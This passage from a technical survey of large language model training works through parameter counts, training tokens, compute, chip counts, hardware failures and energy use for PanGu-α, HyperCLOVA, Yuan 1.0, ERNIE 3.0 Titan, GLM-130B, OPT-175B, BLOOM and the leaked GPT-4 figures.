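| 256 | 14.7 billion | 1.427 | 0.005 |

The last doubling added 7.3 billion parameters and hardly improved the model.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) derives a scaling law for mixture-of-experts models from training runs with up to hundreds of experts and hundreds of billions of parameters, using three routing methods. The law treats the number of parameters and the computation per token as separate quantities, and increasing either one improves the model. It also gives any mixture-of-experts model an "effective parameter count", which allows its size to be compared with that of dense models. Extra experts helped less as the underlying dense model grew, which suggested that the design might lose its advantage in very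 large models.

Clark and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, about 130 billion tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues varied the training length and the size of the experts, and concluded the opposite, that the advantage over dense models grows with the compute budget. Reflection AI's 2026 model Beam still uses a mixture of experts, with about 21 total parameters for each active one, compared with 12 for GLaM and about 1,000 for Switch-C.

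## Large dense models from China and South Korea

During 2021, four companies in China and South Korea announced dense models larger than GPT-3: Huawei's PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA from the South Korean internet company Naver, Yuan 1.0 from the Chinese server maker Inspur, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan from the Chinese search company Baidu. Tsinghua University's GLM-130B followed in 2022, with fewer parameters than GPT-3 but almost exactly as much training compute. As far as the published figures show, none of the four 2021 models used more training compute than GPT-3. Baidu published ERNIE 3.0 Titan's results while the model was still in training, and PanGu-α's developers described their model as under-trained.

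The compute column below applies the 6ND rule. The other figures come from the developers, except PanGu-α's training tokens, which are an estimate.

| Model | Parameters | Corpus | Training tokens | Chips | Days | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 1.1 TB | about 41 billion | 2,048, later 1,024 Ascend 910 | not given | 5.1 × 10²² |
| HyperCLOVA | 82 billion (204 billion announced) | 562 billion tokens | 150 billion, later 300 billion | 1,024 A100 | 13.4 for the first 150 billion | 7.4 × 10²², later 1.5 × 10²³ |
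| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion | 5 TB | 180 billion | 2,128 GPUs, type not given | not given | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | 4 TB | not given | V100s, number not given, and up to 1,920 Ascend 910 | not given | unknown |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | about 2.5 TB | 400 billion | 768 A100 | 58 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

### PanGu-α: how many tokens?

Huawei built PanGu-α with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and Peking University. The largest version has 64 layers and a width of 16,384 (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021, *PanGu-α*). That makes 206.2 billion parameters in the layers and 0.7 billion in the token table, close to the published total of 207.0 billion. The developers split the model into 16 pipeline stages, split each layer across eight chips, and ran 16 copies, for a total of 2,048 chips (16 × 8 × 16). Partway through training, they moved the run to 1,024 chips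 to free the rest for other experiments.

The number of training tokens is much harder to establish. Zeng and colleagues list 130,000 steps with batches of 2,048 sequences, then another 130,000 with batches of 1,024. Each sequence has 1,024 tokens, so the total would be 409 billion.

Outside accounts from the same year put the number of training tokens at about a tenth of that. VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3*, from the week of publication, gives 40 billion. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) lists PanGu-α's training compute as 796.3 petaflop/s-days and gives the formula used, which counts eight FLOP per parameter per token to include recomputation. For 207 billion parameters, that implies 41.5 billion tokens. Both figures probably come from the PanGu-α paper's chart of training loss, which shows the number of tokens on the horizontal axis.

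The smaller figure is more likely to be right. The literal total is ten times 40.9 billion, so one extra zero in the step counts would explain the difference. Or the batch sizes could be wrong, since 2,048 and 1,024 are also the numbers of chips in the two phases. Zeng and colleagues also write that the loss was still falling when training ended, and call their models "still under-trained". The larger figure would mean more tokens per parameter than GPT-3, and in 2021 it would have been odd to stress that such a model was under-trained.

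Two other checks don't settle it:

- The paper gives no training time. At 30 percent of the Ascend 910's peak rate of 256 teraFLOP/s, 41 billion tokens would take about five days and 409 billion about 50. Either fits between December 2020, the date of the newest web pages in the corpus, and April 2021.
- A table of data sources lists epochs that add up to 318 billion tokens. But the epochs and the shares in that table contradict each other. For e-books they imply a total of 104 billion training tokens, and for the public datasets 920 billion.

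PanGu-α trained on 41 billion tokens, or 0.2 per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3 and 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG. Its training compute was 5.1 × 10²² FLOP, about 16 percent of GPT-3's. If the literal figure of 409 billion tokens were right, the compute would be 62 percent more than GPT-3's, so the token count is best listed as an estimate. GPT-3 trained on about seven times as many tokens as PanGu-α. VentureBeat's figures of 40 billion for PanGu-α and 499 billion for GPT-3 imply a factor of twelve because the second is the size of GPT-3's corpus, not the number of tokens it trained on.

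### The PanGu-α that people could use

The developers also trained versions with 2.6 billion and 13.1 billion parameters. According to the same table of steps and batches, which may have errors here too, the 13-billion version trained on 88 billion tokens, or 6.7 per parameter. That ratio is more than 30 times the largest version's. The largest version has 16 times as many parameters as the 13-billion version but took only about seven times as much compute.

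The largest version predicted held-out text better than the 13-billion-parameter version, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.59 compared with 17.69. However, the test text came from Common Crawl, which supplied 63 percent of the largest version's training data and only 10 percent of the smaller one's. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more training on that kind of text.

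Zeng and colleagues ran benchmark tests only on the 2.6-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of PanGu-α. For the 200-billion version, they show samples of its writing. Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction* explains that the largest model's files run to terabytes, which made testing slow and laborious. The page has download links for the two smaller versions but not for the largest. A year later, the Chinese abstract of *鹏程·盘古* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless described the 200-billion model as fully open-source.

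Wu and colleagues compare Yuan 1.0 with "PanGu-α" on CMRC2018, a Chinese reading test, and report average scores of 27.37 and 10.37. The 10.37 is the average of 1.46 and 19.28, the two scores Zeng and colleagues published for the 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α. But another table in the Yuan paper lists PanGu-α with 200 billion parameters, so a reader would naturally conclude that Yuan had beaten a model of nearly its own size.

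*PanGu-Σ* (2023) describes Huawei's next large model, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.085 trillion parameters, some of them taken from PanGu-α. Huawei trained it on 329 billion tokens, about eight times as many as PanGu-α, over 100 days on 512 Ascend 910 chips.

### HyperCLOVA: 204 billion announced, 82 billion described

Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021 with 204 billion parameters. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which followed in September, describes eight versions, the largest with 82 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues call that version "mid-size". The paper's figures for tokens, chips and training days therefore describe the 82-billion-parameter version, not the 204-billion-parameter model.

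The training of the 82-billion-parameter version is well documented. Naver trained it on 150 billion tokens in 13.4 days with 1,024 A100s. By the 6ND rule, this took 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 20 percent of what the chips could have done at their peak rate. That utilization is low for A100s but within the normal range for the period.

Two token counts are correct for HyperCLOVA because they refer to different copies of the model. Kim and colleagues ran their main comparisons on a copy saved after 150 billion tokens, because their models hadn't all reached the same point in training. Naver's product used a copy trained on 300 billion tokens, or 3.7 per parameter, which is more than twice GPT-3's ratio. Training that copy took 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under half of GPT-3's total.

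### Yuan 1.0: more compute than GPT-3, or less?

Yuan 1.0 has 76 layers and a width of 16,384, which gives 244.8 billion parameters, excluding the token embedding table. Wu and colleagues list 245.73 billion. They kept the number of layers low and the width high to keep the chips busy, much as AI21 did with Jurassic-1.

Inspur filtered 866 terabytes of web pages, plus books, news and encyclopedias, down to 5 terabytes of Chinese text. It trained the model on only 180 billion tokens, or 0.73 per parameter. If the filtered text had as many bytes per token as PanGu-α's corpus, it would contain over a trillion tokens, so the training run used perhaps a sixth of it.

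Excluding recomputation, training Yuan took 3,070 petaflop/s-days, or 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 16 percent less than the 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3. Wu and colleagues report a higher figure for Yuan, 4,095 petaflop/s-days, because they include recomputation, which the GPT-3 figure leaves out.

The 2,128 GPUs held seven copies of the model, each split across 304 GPUs, and ran at 45 percent of their peak rate. The paper doesn't give the type of GPU or the length of the run. If the 45 percent includes recomputed work, training would have taken about two weeks on A100s or five weeks on V100s.

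### ERNIE 3.0 Titan: published during training

Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory published ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December 2021 and called it the largest Chinese dense model so far. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, give its main part 48 layers and a width of 12,288. The usual formula would make that only 87 billion parameters. The difference is in the feed-forward blocks, which expand each list of numbers to 16 times its length instead of four. Their two matrices hold 32 × width² parameters and the attention block holds 4 × width², so the multiplier is 36:

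36 × 48 × 12,288² = 260.9 billion

Baidu chose this shape because widening the model would also have enlarged the output table, which already barely fitted on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte chips.

Sun and colleagues write that all their results come from an "insufficiently pre-trained model" that "is still in training". Their account of the training gives no token count for the model. It mentions 300 billion tokens and 28 days on 2,048 V100s, but only to illustrate what training GPT-3 would take.

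The chip count is also uncertain. Baidu used its own V100s as well as Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Laboratory. The figure of 1,920 Ascends comes from a test of how well the software scaled, which *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (2021) also reports. As with Megatron-Turing NLG, the training run may not have used the same number of chips as the test.

### GLM-130B: a run with a fixed end date

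GLM-130B is the best documented of the five. Tsinghua KEG chose its size so that the finished model could run on a single server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. At 2 bytes per parameter, 130 billion parameters take up 260 of the server's 320 gigabytes. The group had 96 such servers for 60 days, and after reading DeepMind's Chinchilla paper it tried to train on as many tokens as possible in that time.

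GLM-130B was trained on 400 billion tokens between 6 May and 3 July 2022, about half of them Chinese and half English. That is 3.1 tokens per parameter. Its developers report 43.3 percent hardware utilisation and 32.5 percent model utilisation, a four-to-three ratio that full recomputation of activations would produce. Training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. At 32.5 percent utilisation, 768 chips would need 46 days for this, but the run took 58. Hardware failures probably account for most of the 12-day difference, since the developers write that they caused the run to fail "numerous times".

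The group also tested GLM-130B during training. Its score on the MMLU exam questions approached GPT-3's 43.9 percent after about 300 billion tokens and reached 44.8 percent at 400 billion. The score was still improving when the group ran out of time, so stopping early probably made the final result lower than it could have been.

GLM-130B has half as many parameters as ERNIE 3.0 Titan, but it also scored higher on all 12 Chinese tasks the group tested. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the two models differ in design and Baidu has not disclosed how many tokens Titan was trained on.

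### Tokens in Chinese, Korean and English

The 6ND rule uses token counts, but they are a poor measure of how much text a model was trained on, particularly in comparisons between languages.

Computers usually store an English letter as one byte and a Chinese character or Korean syllable as three. Kim and colleagues point out that GPT-3's vocabulary starts from bytes, so it can split one Korean syllable into three tokens. Frequent combinations of bytes get their own tokens, but a vocabulary learned mostly from English has few of these for other languages. Chinese text needs fewer tokens when the vocabulary was learned from Chinese. Peng Cheng Laboratory puts PanGu-α's 1.1-terabyte corpus at about 250 billion tokens, which works out to 4.4 bytes, or about one and a half Chinese characters, per token.

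Take the sentence "The capital of China is Beijing" and its Chinese translation, 中国的首都是北京:

| Text and vocabulary | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English, at GPT-3's average of 4.4 bytes per token | 31 | about 7 |
| Chinese, at PanGu-α's average of 4.4 bytes per token | 24 | about 5 or 6 |
| Chinese, with every character split into bytes | 24 | 24 |

In the worst case, shown in the last row, 300 billion tokens would hold 100 billion Chinese characters, compared with about 440 billion at PanGu-α's rate. Vocabularies can also differ within one language, as Jurassic-1's whole-phrase tokens did for English, but that difference was only 39 percent.

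Counting bytes instead of tokens removes the effect of the vocabulary but not of the language, since the Chinese sentence above takes 23 percent fewer bytes than the English one with the same meaning. Test scores are also hard to compare. GovAI's *Trends in China's LLMs*, a survey of 26 models, notes that many of them were trained only on Chinese data and tested only in Chinese.

The choice of vocabulary can also affect a model's performance. Naver's software first split Korean words into grammatical parts, such as a noun and its particle, and then learned tokens from those parts. Kim and colleagues compared this method with two standard ones on models of 1.3 billion parameters. On a Korean reading test, the model using Naver's method got 55.3 percent of answers exactly right, compared with 51.3 percent for byte-based tokens and 45.4 percent for character-based tokens. It did slightly worse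 than the model using byte-based tokens at translating Korean into English.

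## OPT-175B and BLOOM: what open records show about chip counts

In 2022, two developers released models of GPT-3's size together with detailed training records. Meta's OPT-175B, released in May, has 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens on 992 A100s. BLOOM, released in July, was built by BigScience, an open collaboration of hundreds of researchers, on a French public supercomputer. It has 176 billion parameters and processed 366 billion tokens on 384 A100s. Both chip counts come from the developers and agree with the other published details. According to the records, OPT-175B took about two months to train, although it needed only about 34 days of uninterrupted computing. BLOOM lost only around a tenth of its training time.

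### OPT-175B's corpus and training tokens

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) copied GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288, so both models have 174.6 billion parameters. Their corpus holds about 180 billion tokens, or 800 gigabytes, of mostly English text from books, news, web pages and Reddit. That is 4.4 bytes per token, the usual rate for English with this vocabulary, so the 800 gigabytes must be the size of the uncompressed text. The 570 gigabytes reported for GPT-3 is almost certainly a compressed size.

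The figure of 300 billion tokens appears in the paper as the length of the learning-rate schedule. A schedule is weak evidence of how long a run lasted, since Microsoft and Nvidia stopped Megatron-Turing NLG well before the end of theirs. Meta's published notes on the run help here. The web page *OPT-175B*, which collects details from them, gives a total of 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP. The 6ND rule gives only 3.14 × 10²³ for 300 billion tokens, but Nvidia's formula for counting operations, which includes recomputation, gives:

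96 × 300 × 10⁹ × 96 × 12,288² × 1.03 = 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP

So OPT-175B processed 300 billion tokens, going through its corpus about 1.7 times on average. Using the corpus size in the 6ND rule would underestimate its compute by 40 percent, whereas the same mistake overestimates GPT-3's compute.

### 34 days of computing in 63 days

Meta's speed of 147 teraFLOP/s per GPU also seems to include recomputed work. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) describes it as roughly 17 percent higher than Nvidia's researchers had published. That fits the 126 teraFLOP/s for Megatron-Turing NLG, which counts recomputation. (It is also a generous comparison, because that model is three times as large. For a model of GPT-3's size, Nvidia had reported 140.)

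At 147 teraFLOP/s, an uninterrupted run would take:

4.30 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (992 × 147 × 10¹² FLOP/s) = 2.95 × 10⁶ s, or 34 days

Dividing the 6ND total by the same speed gives 25 days, which is too short because that total leaves out recomputation. Hugging Face's *OPT*, a description for people who download the model, gives "roughly ~33 days of continuous training" on 992 GPUs. With recomputation included, the calculation gives exactly 33 days for 1,024 GPUs, the number *OPT-175B* cites from Meta's notes. The extra 32 GPUs would fill four servers, which may have been spares, but this is a guess.

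The real run began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022, which is 63 days counting both dates. Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has said it took 56 days, and *OPT-175B* doesn't explain the difference. When the run was going well, each GPU could do the required arithmetic at about 34 percent of its peak rate. At that speed, the work would have taken 34 days, which is 54 percent of 63 days or 61 percent of 56. Over the 63 days, each GPU averaged 58 teraFLOP/s of required arithmetic, or 19 percent of its peak rate.

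*Lessons from OPT logbook* underestimates the cost of the run by treating it as 33 days long. It estimates $892,000 for renting 1,024 A100s at $1.10 an hour, but renting them for all 63 days of the run would have cost about $1.7 million.

### What stopped the run

Every training step needs results from all the GPUs, so one broken GPU stops the whole run. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures. Each time, engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty servers, removed them, and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. Over two months, Meta removed more than 100 servers, nearly as many as the 124 eight-GPU servers the run used at a time. Because there were far more removals than manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software also restarted the run automatically at least 70 times.

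The training itself also went wrong. Sometimes the loss shot up instead of falling, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue with a lower learning rate. Among other changes during the run, they tried a simpler method of updating the parameters, but it soon stopped making progress and they switched back. A newer version of Nvidia's Megatron software helped and also made training faster.

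Going back to an earlier copy throws away all the work done since, so the GPUs processed more than the 300 billion tokens that contributed to the finished model. Some of the lost time went into steps that Meta later discarded, and some into running more slowly than 147 teraFLOP/s, so the 54 to 61 percent isn't simply the share of time that the machine was switched on.

### How a grant determined BLOOM's size

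Like GLM-130B, BLOOM had to fit into a fixed amount of machine time, in this case on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, explain how they got from the grant to a model size:

1. The grant covered 52 servers with eight A100s each for 18 weeks. They set four servers aside as spares, which left 384 GPUs, or 1,161,216 GPU-hours.
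2. They assumed that each GPU would do 100 teraFLOP/s of required arithmetic. That makes 4.18 × 10²³ FLOP, which they reduced to 3.89 × 10²³ to allow for downtime and other inefficiencies.
3. They wanted 300 to 400 billion training tokens, so that the rarer languages would get enough text. By the 6ND rule, this leaves room for about 160 to 215 billion parameters.
4. For a model of that size, the theory that AI21 had used for Jurassic-1 recommends 70 to 80 layers. They tested the speed of 20 designs and chose one with 70 layers and a width of 14,336.

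BLOOM's layers hold 172.6 billion parameters, and its large vocabulary for 46 human and 13 programming languages adds 3.6 billion. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, list 176.247 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 250,680 tokens, but they also write that the vocabulary size had to be divisible by 128, which 250,680 isn't. Adding the 200 tokens they reserved for later use gives 250,880, which is divisible by 128 and reproduces the published parameter count exactly.

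Following a scaling law would have led to a very different model from BLOOM. The planning team fitted its own law to smaller runs, using the 2020 method, and calculated an optimal size of 392 billion parameters, trained on only 165 billion tokens. The team treated this size as an upper limit. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper came out while BLOOM was training, and the team read it as recommending about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens for the same amount of compute.

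In the planning paper, Le Scao and colleagues argue that they could hardly have followed this advice even if they had known it earlier, because good multilingual text was scarce. Their corpus, ROOTS, holds 341 billion tokens (1.61 terabytes), so training on a trillion tokens would have taken about three passes through it. That now looks less of an obstacle than it did in 2022, because later research found that repeating data works fairly well for up to about four passes.

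BigScience made one small change in response to DeepMind's paper. It had planned to train BLOOM on its corpus of 341 billion tokens once, but it added 25 billion tokens of repeated text, so the model trained on 366 billion in total. The learning-rate schedule ran to 410 billion, the most the team thought it might have time for.

### BLOOM's average speed

The run used 1,082,990 GPU-hours, which is 117.5 days on 384 GPUs and 93 percent of the planned time. By the 6ND rule, the compute was:

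6 × 176.2 billion × 366 billion = 3.87 × 10²³ FLOP

This is within 1 percent of the budget. Dividing it by the GPU-hours gives the average speed:

3.87 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (1,082,990 × 3,600 s) = 99 × 10¹² FLOP/s

Each GPU therefore averaged 99 teraFLOP/s of required arithmetic over nearly four months, almost exactly the 100 the team had assumed and 32 percent of the A100's peak rate. The result is a good check on the published figures, because the GPU-hours don't depend on the model's size or its number of training tokens.

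In the BLOOM paper, Le Scao and colleagues report 156 teraFLOP/s for their fastest set-up. This is much higher than 99 partly because their software used Nvidia's formula, which includes recomputed work. Counted the same way, the average for the whole run was about 135 teraFLOP/s, or 86 percent of the fastest speed.

The time lost was also small. In the speed test of the chosen design, a training step took 105 seconds. At that rate, the full run of about 87,300 steps would have taken 106 days. It actually took 117.5.

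### Why BLOOM lost less time than OPT-175B

BigScience had one or two GPU failures a week. Spare servers took over automatically, and the software saved a copy of the model every three hours, so each failure lost an hour and a half of training on average. In total, these failures took up less than 2 percent of the training time. A software bug and full disks caused longer stops of 5 to 10 hours. The loss shot up only once, and the model recovered quickly.

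Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024) points out that a run with more GPUs should stop more often. To compare runs of different sizes, one can multiply the number of GPUs by the number of days and divide by the number of interruptions. The table includes Meta's Llama 3 405B, a much larger run from 2024, with figures from Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*.

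| Run | GPUs | Interruptions | GPU-days per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 a week | 1,300 to 2,700 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | at least 105 in 63 days | at most 600 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 2,100 |

The BLOOM row counts only GPU failures, so it makes BLOOM look slightly more reliable than it was. Even so, failures stopped OPT-175B's run at least five times as often as BLOOM's, though it had only 2.6 times as many GPUs. The number of chips explains only part of this difference, and the rest probably comes from the particular machines Meta used.

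The number format may explain the difference in training problems. BigScience had trained a trial model with 104 billion parameters on V100s, and its loss went up and never recovered. The team suspected that the cause was the 16-bit format, which can't represent very large numbers. The A100 also supports bfloat16, another 16-bit format with a much wider range but less precision, and BigScience used bfloat16 for BLOOM. Meta kept OPT-175B's parameters in the older format.

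### From 384 chips to 10,000

GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM have nearly the same number of parameters, and their training compute differs by less than a quarter, but their chip counts differ much more.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 174.6 billion | 174.6 billion | 176.2 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 366 billion |
| Compute (6ND) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 3.14 × 10²³ | 3.87 × 10²³ |
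| Chips | 10,000 V100s (assumed) | 992 A100s | 384 A100s |
| Days | 14.8 (calculated from the 10,000) | 63 | 117.5 |
| Chip-days | 148,000 | 62,500 | 45,100 |
| Average teraFLOP/s per chip | 24.6 | 58 | 99 |

GPT-3's reported chip count is 26 times BLOOM's. BLOOM's chips did the required arithmetic four times as fast as GPT-3's, partly because the A100's peak rate is 2.5 times the V100's and partly because BigScience used a larger share of each chip's peak rate. BLOOM's run also lasted eight times as long as the 14.8 days listed for GPT-3. If both models had needed the same amount of compute, these two differences would make GPT-3's chip count 32 times BLOOM's, but BLOOM needed more compute, which lowers the ratio to 26.

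The fourfold difference in speed is well established, but the eightfold difference in time is not, because the 14.8-day figure is based on an assumed 10,000 chips. If OpenAI had trained for as long as BigScience, it would have needed only about 1,260 V100s, 3.3 times BLOOM's count. Most of the apparent gap in chip counts may therefore come from that assumption.

GPT-3's total of 148,000 chip-days may also exclude lost time. If OpenAI lost as large a share of its time as Meta did, and the measured speed doesn't already reflect that, the real total was between 240,000 and 270,000 chip-days. The minimum number of chips needed to finish the run in time would rise in proportion.

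### Energy as a check on chip time

Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, estimate that BLOOM's final run used 433,196 kilowatt-hours. They calculated this by multiplying the GPU-hours by 400 watts, the A100's maximum rated power, so it provides no evidence beyond the GPU-hours themselves.

Luccioni and colleagues also measured the power of the machine's A100 section, which drew 200 kilowatts during training. Infrastructure such as cooling and networking used 27 kilowatts, the servers used 64 just by being switched on, and the training itself used 109. Over 117.5 days, 200 kilowatts comes to about 564 megawatt-hours. Their total is higher, at 690 megawatt-hours, because they add the energy for infrastructure and idle servers, based on measured power, to the calculated 433 megawatt-hours. That would mean an average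 of 245 kilowatts, more than the section drew, so they probably counted some of the electricity twice.

Luccioni and colleagues infer from Meta's published emissions that OPT-175B used 324 megawatt-hours, and conclude that BLOOM used slightly more. But at 400 watts per GPU, 324 megawatt-hours would power 992 GPUs for 34 days, which is how long OPT-175B's run would have taken without interruptions. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a later group of models, applies one formula to OPT-175B and BLOOM and gets 82 tonnes of carbon dioxide for OPT-175B, which also works out to about 34 days. The comparison is therefore between an uninterrupted run of OPT-175B and BLOOM's actual run. Over the full 63 days of its actual run, OPT-175B's GPUs could have used up to 600 megawatt-hours, so it may well have used more energy than BLOOM.

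Emissions alone are an even poorer guide to chip time, because they depend on where the electricity comes from. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, while published figures range from 50 to 80. The difference comes from the paper's assumptions about location and electricity supply. BLOOM was trained on Jean Zay, which runs largely on French nuclear power.

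### The final run and the whole project

The chip counts and compute totals above are for the final run. BigScience also published what the rest of the project used. This table groups Luccioni and colleagues' figures, which again assume that the GPUs drew their maximum power.

| Part of the project | Energy (MWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of BLOOM | 433 | 37% |
| Trial model with 104 billion parameters | 267 | 23% |
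| Smaller models | 362 | 31% |
| Testing the models | 43 | 4% |
| Data processing, speed tests and other work | 58 | 5% |

The final run used 31 percent of the project's 3.46 million GPU-hours. But 2.2 million of the project's hours were on V100s, which are much slower and draw less power. If the hours are weighted by each chip's peak rate, the final run accounts for about half of the project's computing capacity.

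Some of the other work produced five smaller versions of BLOOM, with 0.6 to 7.1 billion parameters, which BigScience also released. Training all five on 341 billion tokens each would take 7 percent of the main model's compute, so most of the remaining energy went into experiments. If BigScience kept the four spare servers free throughout the run, they add about 90,000 GPU-hours, or 8 percent.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the total for OPT-175B was roughly twice the published figure once they included experiments, smaller models and downtime. Luccioni and colleagues compare this with BLOOM's ratio, but the two figures treat downtime differently. Meta's published figure is for a run without interruptions, so the doubling covers the lost weeks as well as the experiments, while BLOOM's 37 percent already includes its downtime. Experiments were therefore probably a smaller part of Meta's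 project than of BigScience's.

Other projects may have used far more computing for experiments. Meta AI wrote in its announcement that research and development can in some cases take ten times as many resources as the final run. At that ratio, a project with a final run as large as BLOOM's would use about 12 million A100-hours in all, or about three and a half years on 384 GPUs.

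## GPT-4 and other models whose size was not published

The largest model trained in 2021 and 2022 was probably OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023 without publishing its size, training data or hardware. Leaked figures from 2023 describe a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, 280 billion of them active, trained on 13 trillion tokens with about 25,000 A100s. The main figures are consistent with one another, but they come from unnamed sources and OpenAI has never confirmed them. There is better evidence that GPT-4 took several times as much compute as PaLM, whose training run was the largest with published figures.

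### What OpenAI withheld, and why

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, a safety document that OpenAI published with the model. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted a message in August 2026 that gave the exact day as 8 August.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 is a transformer trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then trained further using human feedback. OpenAI withheld other details, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It said it would share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

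OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But its chart of the prediction shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers can't work out the total from it.

In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published in the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wong (2023) rejected the safety reason. They argued that OpenAI kept the design secret because "what they've built is replicable", and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and others to match it soon. This is an objection only to the safety reason, since a company worried about competition would want to hide a design that rivals can copy. Someone who thinks the spread of such models is dangerous could also treat easy copying as a reason for secrecy.

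Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) raise a different objection, about accountability. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they point out that customers of a closed model can't easily tell when the provider has changed it. They argue that letting outsiders check some technical details would build trust without letting a competitor rebuild the model. This is a good argument for disclosing a model's identity and updates, but it doesn't require a full account of the training data or hardware.

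Google followed OpenAI's example two months later and withheld the size of PaLM 2.

### The leaked figures

In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, described GPT-4 as eight models with 220 billion parameters each. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes a reply from Soumith Chintala, a founder of the PyTorch software, that he "might have heard the same". He added that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it out loud.

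On 10 July, Patel and Wong published a much more detailed account compiled from many sources. Only subscribers could read the figures, but summaries soon appeared on Twitter and Pastebin. LifeArchitect's page *GPT 4* has a longer copy that includes the active parameters and the number of epochs.

| | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Layers | 120 |
| Experts | 16 with about 111 billion parameters each, two used per token |
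| Shared attention parameters | about 55 billion |
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion |
| Training tokens | about 13 trillion, counting repeats |
| Chips | about 25,000 A100s |
| Training time | 90 to 100 days |
| Training cost | about $63 million |

The parameter counts are consistent. Sixteen experts plus the attention blocks total 1,831 billion parameters, and two experts plus the attention blocks total 277 billion.

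The split between experts and attention is also plausible. A standard feed-forward block has twice as many parameters as the attention block, and the leaked ratio is 111 to 55. With 120 layers, both numbers fit a width of about 10,700, somewhat narrower than GPT-3. This is mild support at best, because someone inventing the figures could have used the usual parameter formula, and OpenAI may not have used standard attention blocks.

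Hotz's version gives nearly the same total, 1.76 trillion. His figure of 220 billion is almost exactly the combined size of the two experts that each token uses in the later version. The two accounts therefore probably come from the same information, which Hotz or his source slightly garbled, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

### Testing the leak with both compute methods

From the active parameters and the tokens, the 6ND rule gives:

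6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At their peak rate, the chips could have performed the following in 95 days:

25,000 × 8.2 × 10⁶ s × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model utilisation would be 34 percent, with a range from 32 percent for a 100-day run to 36 percent for a 90-day run. This is believable, since BigScience averaged 32 percent with the same type of chip.

The figures are consistent only with a mixture-of-experts model. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters would have needed 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on the same tokens, more than twice what the chips could have done at peak speed. Even a dense model with a trillion parameters would have needed 22 percent more than the chips could have done.

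Some details fit less well:

- The summaries list RefinedWeb among the sources of training text. Its developers released that collection in mid-2023, long after GPT-4 had finished training. Someone may have guessed at this part, or used the name loosely for filtered web pages.
- GPT-4 supposedly runs on 128 GPUs, with each layer split across eight of them and the layers divided into 16 pipeline stages. But 120 layers don't divide evenly into 16 stages. OpenAI could have put seven layers in some stages and eight in others, though developers usually avoid this.
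- The longer copy gives the work for one generated token as 560 teraFLOP. Two FLOP for each of 280 billion parameters is 560 gigaFLOP, a thousand times less. This is only a slip in the units.

The two compute methods agree, but this is weaker evidence than it was for BLOOM, whose GPU-hours came from the machine's own records. Anyone who had the parameter and token counts could have calculated a plausible number of chips and days. The leaked figures are coherent, and the people who compiled them clearly understood how such models work, but the figures could still be false.

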